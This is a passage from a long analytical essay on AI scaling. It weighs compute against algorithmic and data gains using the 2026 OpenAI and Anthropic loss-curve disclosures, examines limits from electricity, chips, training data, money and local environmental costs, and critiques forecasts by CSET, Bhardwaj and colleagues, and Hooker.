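All these estimates count any gain that didn't come from compute as algorithmic, including gains from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of algorithms from that of training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, because loss on a given text isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

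At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, the collections covered far more of the web, and developers had trained separate programs to select the most useful pages for training. The two kinds of improvement were nearly independent, so the better models also made training more efficient on the older text.

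Together they give a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below both threefold and sixfold. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and any method that companies kept secret. Its models also used a million times less compute than many of today's, so it would mostly miss innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think it mainly made large amounts of compute usable, by preventing failures that occur as models, training runs and clusters grow. The resulting bigger runs use more FLOP, so this contribution gets counted as compute. Careful selection of text may also help small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. For both reasons the small-scale result is a poor guide to the frontier, and the first also makes the split between compute and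 algorithms somewhat arbitrary.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss

The laboratories have far more information about their own models than these studies contain, and some of it became public in November 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's latest internal model, and found a break in February 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022.

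More compute is an obvious possible cause of the bend in OpenAI's loss, since OpenAI ran its largest training project in 2026. Better methods are another. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that techniques that became available during the year made pretraining about three times as efficient, and that OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes kept training existing base models instead of starting again. AI assistance could have sped up the search for such methods. A change in how OpenAI measured the loss could also have exaggerated the bend.

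METR's hypothesis about extra output tokens might explain why capability indexes didn't follow the loss, but it doesn't explain why the loss fell. The hypothesis comes from a research note that Techkoll describes as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual reports.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that METR left out the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements its researchers had saved up, and then used spare computing power for a few larger runs in quick succession. The dates fit, because Spud falls close to the break and GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is enough time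 for a training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

A rough calculation supports gw. Under the 2020 scaling law, cutting loss from 0.90 to 0.878, one year's progress at the old rate, takes about 1.6 times the effective compute. Cutting it from 0.90 to 0.744, one year's progress at the new rate, takes about 45 times. A law in which loss cannot fall below a floor gives smaller multiples, such as 1.35 and 12 with an invented floor of 0.4 and an exponent of 0.15. The true constants for OpenAI's test are unknown. If the standard estimates are right, compute and algorithms together should multiply effective compute by roughly 13 to 26 a year, which is much closer to the growth needed for the new rate than for the old one. OpenAI's slow pretraining progress before 2026 therefore looks like the abnormal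 part.

The list of models is consistent with this. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3 and notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a much earlier model. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by a little over 0.04 a year on average. If OpenAI was catching up with its delayed plans, that average is a better basis for forecasting than 0.156.

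Even if gw is right, the split between compute and algorithms remains open. The explanation involves both, since it combines two years of saved-up algorithmic research with spare computing power. It explains why the two arrived together, and that timing makes their contributions harder to separate.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, responds to METR's report on Anthropic by looking at each laboratory's best models separately. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If each laboratory sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, rather than the result of AI agents helping with research. This compares only two noisy curves, but it is a reason not to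 assume that one good year's rate of progress will continue.

### Anthropic's figures

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published a loss curve in response to OpenAI's. In the accompanying post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of the year's Claude models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels, because each company measures loss on its own code.

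Kaplan's main evidence that loss doesn't measure a large part of progress is that some models have similar losses but very different abilities. The table shows OpenAI's losses, as reported by oaoage, and scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

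GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model. Its loss is clearly lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points higher. o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, so it beats GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite being worse at predicting text. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

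This is strong evidence against treating pretraining as the only source of progress. It is less clear evidence about compute in general, because reinforcement learning uses compute too, and OpenAI increased that compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Both models also reason at length before they answer, which GPT-4.5 doesn't. OpenAI had found a better method that gave it two new ways to use compute, so most of the 22 points could reasonably be credited to either algorithms or compute.

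The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is more informative about the split. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. A Claude model at the limit three years later would have used less than five times as much, or under 1.7-fold growth a year. At 4.3-fold a year, compute would have grown about 80-fold in that time. With 1.7-fold growth, compute's share of progress would be only about 23% if algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, and about 33% if efficiency rose threefold. The two models come from different companies, and Anthropic may have used much more compute for its largest models. Still, the Claude models below the limit are far stronger than GPT-4 and used at most five times as much training compute.

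If outsiders earlier overestimated how much compute newer models used, they credited compute with gains that came from better methods. Using the disclosure to correct their figures would raise the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, at least in studies that relied on Claude models.

Anthropic has some interest in this account. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家, though he can't see their figures. But he also concludes, against the company's interest, that a compute threshold for regulating large developers' models should drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which might cover more of Anthropic's models than of most other companies'. Anthropic has also disclosed information that laboratories normally keep secret. The limit is probably reliable, but "dominated" is a summary by people who have seen the evidence and haven't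 published most of it.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with the small training runs if Anthropic uses a great deal of compute on experiments that lead to better methods. Those methods count entirely as algorithms when effective compute is split between compute and algorithms, so algorithms can account for most of it even at a company whose researchers would get little done without their chips.

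### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the report attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

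This explanation and Kaplan's post could both be true, even of the same company, because they explain different things. Kaplan was describing where several years of growth came from, while Google DeepMind was explaining why one model came out above a trend line that already reflected years of better methods. Suppose a company's index rises 15 points in a normal year, 10 from algorithms and 5 from compute. If the contribution from compute doubles one year, the index rises 20 points. Compute then explains all of the extra 5 points and half of the total rise.

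"Organizational investment" is also vague. It could mean more researchers working on better algorithms, in which case part of the gain attributed to it should count as algorithmic progress. If some of the extra compute went to experiments, it too would have contributed through better methods. Google DeepMind's figures don't separate these effects.

A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave more of the credit to AI itself. He told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors were a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and how quickly Google released them, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google released four of the models between October 13 and November 18. AI tools helped design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs.

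The October report came out with the first of those models, so its findings may not apply to the later ones. Both statements could also be true if AI assistance made up for research getting harder, because it would then be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. A safety report is also meant for judging whether AI research has accelerated enough to be dangerous, while an interview with a business newspaper is a chance to impress investors. The report deserves more weight than a remark because it at least includes an index and a share of code changes, but neither source gives a figure for how much of Gemini 4 came from compute.

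### The missing comparison

To work out the split for one year at one company, researchers would want scores for four models: last year's method and this year's method, each with last year's compute and with this year's. Two of them normally exist, because the company built them. The other two are the ones nobody trains. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| | Last year's compute | This year's compute |
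|---|---|---|
| Last year's method | 100 | 108 |
| This year's method | 112 | 124 |

The total gain is 24 points. Compute alone adds 8 and the new method alone adds 12, which leaves 4 points that appear only when the two are combined. This happens when an innovation works better at larger scale. One fair way to divide the gain is to average over the two possible orders. Compute adds 8 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so it gets 10 of the 24, or 42%, and the method gets 14. Someone who reports only one order could honestly say that compute contributed a third of the progress or half of it, depending on the order they chose.

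A company wouldn't need to train the missing models at full size. AI companies test new methods on series of smaller models before committing to a large run, so they probably have most of the necessary curves already. Davidson has called on them to publish such data.

The most useful addition for existing models would be the training compute used to reach each point on the published loss curves, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. With OpenAI's figures, anyone could test gw's account by checking whether loss has fallen more since February 2026 than the extra compute would predict. Capability scores at a fixed limit on test-time compute would help separate the effect of better training from that of longer answers. Figures for the compute researchers use in experiments would show how much hardware went into the progress credited to algorithms.

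Kaplan has offered to work with OpenAI and others on shared measures. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants these to cover general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Such measures would show how fast the most advanced models are improving, but without the compute figures, nobody outside the companies could use them to tell how much of that improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms.

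## Can the resources that scaling uses keep growing?

Brute-force scaling needs inputs that grow exponentially, so it fails as a strategy once any essential input stops growing fast enough, even if that input hasn't run out. Training requires chips, electricity, text, money and time together, and more chips don't help without the electricity to run them. The slowest-growing input therefore limits how fast scaling can continue, unless developers can use less of it or replace it.

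The CSET report *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) expected training compute to stop growing at its then-current rate within two to three years. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) also called that rate unsustainable. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) adds that the industry postpones its limits by shifting costs to other people.

If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will multiply by about a thousand in five years (4⁵ = 1,024) and by about a million in ten. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run would take about 10³⁰ FLOP in 2031 and 10³³ in 2036. Cost would grow more slowly than compute because chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Power also grows more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use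 most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the capacity of OpenAI's data centers roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The table extends these rates.

| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, growing fourfold a year | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Cost of that compute, if chips keep improving | 1 | 140 | 19,000 |
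| Power of OpenAI's data centers, tripling each year | 1.9 GW | 460 GW | 112,000 GW |

The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That is an average of about 3,300 GW. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling and ran at full power, the company would use 14% of that average by the end of 2030 and all of it during 2032. Growth at this rate has to end within a few years, but it is harder to say which input will slow it first, and when.

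### Electricity

Data centers used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA notes that 950 TWh is slightly more than Japan uses today, but only about 3% of the world's electricity.

The world can probably generate this much power, but delivering it to a single site is harder. A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), a large AI center can draw more than 100 MW, and xAI's Colossus in Memphis needs around 300 MW. In the UK, 140 proposed data centers could need a total of 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers rarely build everything they propose, but grid operators have to plan for the requests.

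A data center can open in two to three years, but the energy system around it takes longer, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, electrical transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks. Because of these bottlenecks, the agency kept its central forecast for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, even though investment had boomed since then. It expects electricity use by AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year. Enlit reports that their use rose 50% in 2025.

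If that forecast is right, a laboratory can't quadruple its compute every year just by using more electricity. It has to get more computation from each kilowatt-hour, or take power from other users of AI. A projection by Epoch AI, which Bhardwaj and colleagues quote, shows how far efficiency might help. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, on 16,000 chips that drew about 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected a fourfold saving from more efficient hardware, a twofold saving from less precise arithmetic and a threefold saving from a longer run:

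5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

The run would therefore still need about 200 times the power, or more than 5 GW. The longer run uses the same amount of energy but spreads it over more time, so the site draws less power at any moment.

Companies have several ways to deal with a slow grid. Microsoft signed a $10 billion deal for 10.5 GW of renewable energy by 2030, and demand from AI is bringing the Three Mile Island nuclear plant back into service. Some data centers rely on coal plants or fossil-fueled backup generators. A developer can also spread a training run across several sites, so no single grid connection has to supply all the power.

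### Chips and memory

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of new chips has grown recently.

Training compute can grow faster than chip production for a while because the leading laboratories use only some of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total, and OpenAI used 10 to 15%. Much of the rest went to running other companies' models or selecting posts and advertisements for social media feeds.

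Epoch AI gives a simple example of how quickly this room could disappear. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's.

Chip production is slow to expand. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years, and the machines for upgrading an existing one take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Memory is also a bottleneck, according to the IEA, and so is advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory in one unit. Chips used for training spend much of their time moving numbers in and out of memory, so making more processors doesn't help unless memory production keeps up.

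Laboratories respond by signing contracts with several suppliers and renting existing capacity. In 2026 Anthropic expanded its deals with Amazon and Google. It also agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for capacity that included all of Colossus 1, with computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Deals like this move chips between companies without adding to the total, and the hourly price of renting a graphics chip rose by about 30% that year.

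### Training data

If developers keep Chinchilla's balance of model size and text, the text they need grows with the square root of compute. When compute grows fourfold a year, the text must therefore double every year. A developer who started with 20 trillion tokens would need 640 trillion after five years and about 20 quadrillion after ten. Language datasets had grown by only about 1.7-fold a year, according to figures that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite, and public text written by people seemed to be reaching its peak.

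The usual response to the shortage is to train on synthetic data, but Bhardwaj and colleagues expect this to fail because of model collapse. Rare facts and phrasings appear less often in a model's output than in human writing. A model trained on that output produces them even less often, and after several generations they disappear. Experiments published in *Nature* in 2024 showed this. The growing amount of machine-written text on the web also makes human text harder to collect. Wordfreq, a project that tracked how often people use words, shut down in 2024 because generative AI had "polluted the data".

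Synthetic data may still work in practice despite these experiments, because laboratories can throw out bad text, mix the rest with human writing, and use programs to check answers in mathematics and code. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that developers kept improving their training data up to 2025, even as machine-written text spread. Reinforcement learning also needs less human text, because the model generates its own attempts. The shortage is likely to matter more in subjects such as history or law, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

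### Money

Epoch AI estimated that spending on AI chips and data centers was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of the world's economic output, and it takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the buildout.

So far, the leading laboratories have been able to increase their compute faster than total spending grew because they were taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once their share stops growing, quadrupling their compute each year would require total spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed the world's present annual output in 2034. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

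Investors may stop long before that, because they don't know what they will earn. According to a 2024 estimate quoted by Bhardwaj and colleagues, some of the largest technology companies needed roughly $600 billion in annual revenue to break even on their AI data centers and were about $500 billion short. Sales have grown very quickly since then. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But spending has grown too, so higher sales don't show that the investment will pay off.

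### Construction time

Larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning an AI project to deploying the finished model, for different levels of investment in compute:

| Investment | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
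| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute takes roughly a year longer than the last. This could slow growth as well as delay it, because few investors would pay for a thousandfold increase all at once when the returns are so uncertain. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see how much money the new models make, and then decide about the next one. Three increases that take two, three and four years would take nine years in total, compared with six if each took two years.

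Epoch AI estimated when OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, would have a trillion-dollar cluster. It would have one around 2030 if its compute kept growing at the recent rate of 2.2-fold a year, or around 2035 with longer lead times. The estimate covers a company's whole stock of compute, but training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if laboratories used a larger share of their chips for training.

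Some companies can build faster than this. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Investors might also judge a model by its test results without waiting for sales. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large as it estimated, but still expects a slowdown.

The slowdown hadn't reached OpenAI by 2026. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 figure. Companies were evidently starting new projects before the previous ones had earned back their costs, which is risky but removes much of the delay. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, in line with its earlier estimate. The longest waits in the table, for new chip factories, apply only at higher spending, so they could still plausibly cause a slowdown later.

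The length of training runs is also limited. Epoch AI expects runs for frontier language models to reach nine months around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Beyond nine months, a developer would usually do better to start later with improved chips and methods. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so if runs stopped getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

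### Water, emissions and local costs

Data centers use water for cooling, and so do many of the power plants that supply them. Google reported that its data centers consumed 16 billion liters in 2021 and 28 billion in 2023. Chip manufacturing needs extremely pure water, and one factory can use 37 million liters of it a day. All the figures that Bhardwaj and colleagues collected, including these, date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't cover the largest part of the building boom.

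Google's emissions rose by nearly 50% from 2019 to 2023, Microsoft's by 29% from 2020 to 2023, and Meta's by 66% from 2021 to 2023. These totals cover everything the companies do, so AI is responsible for only some of the increase. Figures for single models are more precise, but few companies publish them. Training BLOOM, an open language model, emitted about 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. About half came from the electricity that the chips used for training, 29% from the data center's idle consumption, and 22% from making the chips.

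In 2022, Lohn and Musser thought the climate impact of training was easy to exaggerate. Training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tons, as much as 460 passengers flying from San Francisco to New York and back, and about six times that many people flew between the two cities every day in 2020. GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much compute, which would produce 1.7 million tons at GPT-3's emissions per FLOP. The real figure must be much lower because chips have improved, but it is no longer comparable to the emissions of a few planeloads of passengers.

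Using a model can also take more energy than training it. For one version of BLOOM, about 590 million requests would use as much energy as training did. A service with 100 million users would reach that total if each user made about six requests.

People who live near a data center may face burdens that its customers never notice. Amazon said its data centers had added $6.4 billion to Oregon's economy and created over 5,000 jobs, but residents there faced higher electricity bills. According to an earlier investigation, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook received $800 million in tax breaks for data centers that created 837 permanent jobs, or almost a million dollars per job. By one estimate, air pollution from data centers will cause 1,300 deaths a year in the US by 2030.

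Google planned a data center in Uruguay during a drought. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that it was expected to emit 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, produce 86 tonnes of hazardous waste and use 7.6 million liters of water, enough for 55,000 people. The water figure is presumably daily, since it works out to about 138 liters per person.

### The feedback loops in *Limits to AI Growth*

Bhardwaj and colleagues list six barriers to scaling: diminishing returns, a shortage of training data, doubtful returns on investment, a shortage of energy, accountability for environmental damage, and organized resistance. The resistance includes residents who oppose data centers, workers who protest against the technology companies that employ them, and content moderators who sue those companies.

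The paper uses system dynamics, the method behind *The Limits to Growth*. That 1972 report modeled population, industry and pollution, and predicted that the world economy would reach its limits within a century. A system dynamics diagram connects causes to effects with arrows. A plus sign means that more of the cause produces more of the effect, and a minus sign means that it produces less. Growth leads to more growth in a reinforcing loop, and to something that slows it down in a balancing loop.

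In the paper's diagram of AI, larger models perform better, their documented performance attracts investment, and the investment pays for still larger models. Hype and competition bring in more money, and better hardware makes larger models possible. Only one loop slows this growth. As models get larger, developers gain less by enlarging them further. Environmental damage and social harm appear as results, but no arrow leads from them back to investment because, according to the paper, nobody holds the companies to account.

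Bhardwaj and colleagues use patterns from system dynamics to describe how the industry responds to limits on performance, data and energy. Companies respond to diminishing returns with more hardware, to a shortage of text with synthetic data, and to a shortage of power with new power plants. Each response lets scaling continue for a while but leaves the original problem in place. The paper concludes that technology companies benefit from this temporary growth while other people bear the harm. It favors "frugal AI", which means judging progress by how few resources a system uses and building smaller models for particular tasks.

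The evidence for the individual links varies a great deal.

| Claimed link | Place in the model | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models lead to better results and more investment | Reinforcing loop | AlexNet and figures on investment |
| Investment and hype increase each other | Reinforcing loop | A sentence of reasoning |
| More hardware leads to higher emissions and resource use | Arrow out of the growth loops | Measurements of chips and models |
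| Synthetic data reduces the supply of usable text | Reinforcing loop | Experiments on model collapse |
| Dependence on new power sources increases energy demand | Reinforcing loop | Attributed to the industry's priorities |
| Public resistance reduces investment | No arrow | Examples of protests and lawsuits |
| Growth destroys its own resources and ends in collapse | General template, with no version for AI | Analogy, plus model collapse |

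None of these links is quantified, and the paper doesn't run a simulation. The diagrams can therefore show how growth might reinforce itself, but not how strongly one thing affects another or when growth will stop, so "temporary" could mean two years or thirty. The claim that companies shift costs to others rests on the local examples, which are good evidence that it happens in some places but don't show the total costs shifted or how much of that total AI causes.

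The model also has no arrow from resistance to investment, which is debatable. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe protests against data centers in many places, and a campaign that blocks a project or delays a permit slows construction. If the model included that arrow, burdens on local communities would be one of the limits on growth.

### CSET's forecast and what happened

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of CSET examined how long the fastest growth in compute could last. OpenAI researchers had found that the compute used for the largest models doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Lohn and Musser calculated that if this trend continued and chip prices stayed constant, training a single model would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson (about $13 billion) by May 2023 and more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026.

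Even if the compute available for a dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. The supply of chips set a similar deadline. If the trend continued, training one model would need every AI chip in every data center for three years by the end of 2025. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already.

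Extending CSET's line to the dates of later models shows how far they fell below it.

| Model | Compute on the 3.4-month trend (FLOP) | Actual or estimated compute (FLOP) | Trend divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 80 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 8.6 × 10³⁰ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 9,000 |

CSET was right about the trend it examined and about the timing, but compute kept growing very quickly, at a lower rate. DeepMind's Gopher, one of the largest models when the report came out, took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Less than five years later, Astra took almost 1,900 times as much, which is nearly fivefold growth a year and close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate. Anyone who read the report as a forecast that brute-force scaling was nearly over would have been badly wrong. At a later event, *How important is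 compute to the future of AI*, CSET still described growth in the largest models' computing needs as slowing.

CSET's biggest mistake was probably about engineering. Lohn and Musser thought traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted developers could split Transformer training across many more chips. The report's example used 4,480 graphics chips, and OpenAI later trained Astra on more than 100,000. Chips also improved faster than in the years before the report, when performance per dollar had barely changed.

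The report was more accurate about where progress would come from. It predicted that developers would rely more on better algorithms, as Anthropic did with its comparatively small training runs in 2026. It also predicted a shift from general models to systems for particular applications, but the leading laboratories kept building general models.

Extrapolating exponential growth reliably shows that a trend has to end, but it is much less reliable for predicting what comes next, because growth can slow and still be fast for years. At today's rate of four- to fivefold a year, compute would require impossible amounts of money and power within a decade, but growth could slow to threefold or twofold a year before then.

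### Limits on growth and limits on use

Defenders of scaling reply that developers keep getting around resource limits through efficiency and substitution. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Developers replaced scarce human text with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and they can replace a missing grid connection with a gas plant. Chips and engineering also both improved more than CSET predicted in its report, which supports this reply.

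If the power available to AI grows 25% a year, compute can quadruple each year only if each unit of electricity delivers 3.2 times as much computation as the year before. Falling energy use per task doesn't directly measure this efficiency gain, because much of the fall comes from smaller models and better algorithms that need fewer operations. It also doesn't guarantee lower total energy use. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 despite the savings, partly because of a rebound effect.

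Substitution often replaces one constraint with another. Synthetic data takes compute to generate, and gas plants need turbines, which the IEA lists as a bottleneck. A company with enough money can usually get around one shortage, but several at once are harder to get around, particularly when every competitor is trying to buy the same equipment.

Companies can keep using an input even if its supply stops growing. A data center with a fixed power supply can train a model of the same size every year, and a bigger one whenever it gets better chips. Companies can also reuse the same text to train new models. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly if spending levels off, because flat spending would still add to the stock of chips for years.

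Total computing power would keep growing, but more slowly, if annual spending on chips stopped rising. For a rough estimate, suppose the computing power of new chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, spending then levels off, and each dollar buys 49% more performance every year. If no chips wear out, the total stock of computing power grows about 13-fold over the next five years, compared with almost 100-fold at the old rate. Its growth slows from 2.5-fold a year to about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the fifth.

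Even constant use can deplete some resources. If data centers and farms pump groundwater faster than rain replaces it, the supply shrinks even if neither uses more than last year. Carbon dioxide also builds up in the atmosphere when emissions stay constant. Bhardwaj and colleagues' warning about collapse is strongest for resources like these, because the damage would continue after AI companies stopped growing.

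## Does growth in AI computing amount to progress?

Few people explicitly equate more computing with progress. The assumption is mostly implicit, as when journalists treat a bigger cluster as a better result or lawmakers single out models by the number of operations used to train them. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) describes a common narrative in which a larger AI system is automatically more valuable, powerful and interesting.

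That narrative treats four different things as one. Inputs are the chips, power and money a company uses. Model size is the number of parameters. Ability is what the model can do, and benefit is the good it does people, whether as income, health, knowledge or saved time. Growth in one can contribute to growth in the next but doesn't guarantee it.

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes how the leading language models grew until GPT-4, which had an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. By the end of 2024, the leading models were about a tenth of that size, although the industry was using more training compute than ever.

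A larger model can also be less able, as Gopher was compared with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of its size.

Finally, a model can improve without becoming much more useful. The travel company Booking.com found that gains in model performance stopped adding value to the business past a certain point, as Varoquaux and colleagues report. Other qualities, such as efficiency and robustness, then mattered more. For example, a slightly better ranking of hotels adds little if customers would have found the right hotel anyway.

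### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, disputes the link between compute and ability. Her main evidence is that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

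Hooker had already made these comparisons in the 2024 essay on compute thresholds, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Among models with up to 13 billion parameters, the best daily scores rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% within two years. More and more large models scored below the best small one.

In a 2025 essay, Hooker argues that adding compute is no longer a dependable route to progress because the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Hooker attributes recent gains to techniques that need little extra training compute, such as fine-tuning models to follow instructions or letting them look things up, and expects future gains from test-time compute, synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, and better ways for people to work with AI. Hooker also argues that the belief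 in scaling has pushed universities to the margins of the field and led companies to stop publishing their research.

The comparisons support only part of this. BLOOM came out in 2022 and Falcon 180B in 2023, while both small models came out in 2024 and used newer methods. The comparisons therefore show that methods improved a great deal, but the effect of size is easier to see between models of the same generation. The small Llama 3 model scored 68% on the MMLU exam, while the 70-billion-parameter version, which Meta released the same day, scored 82%.

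Parameter count is also a poor measure of training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, which estimates six FLOP per parameter per training token, that is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama still outperformed Falcon with less compute, but Falcon used only about five times as much compute despite being 22 times larger.

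Another difficulty is that many small models learn from the outputs of large ones. Hooker acknowledges this in the 2024 essay. It lists training small "students" on data from larger "teachers" among the techniques that make up for compute, and cites Aya 23 as an example. As with DistilBERT, the compute used to train the student doesn't include what was used to train the teacher, though many students can share one teacher.

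Small models do sometimes outperform large ones in fairer comparisons. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models of up to 10 billion parameters with models of at least 70 billion on 1,485 problems. The small models did systematically better on 115 of them, or 7.7%, averaging 66.1% against the large models' 41.5%. The pattern also appeared within the Llama family. But the researchers selected these 115 problems because the small models did better on them, so a large gap is unsurprising, and they found no such pattern on the other 92%.

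Hooker is therefore right that nobody should judge a model by its parameter count, particularly across different years. The "slow death" in the title is harder to establish, because it would require evidence that adding compute to the best current methods brings little improvement, and a leaderboard that mixes models of different ages can't provide that. Hooker also has a commercial stake in the answer. According to *Why Cohere’s ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race*, Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs, which was built on the idea that scaling language models has become inefficient.

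### Problems that don't need a large model

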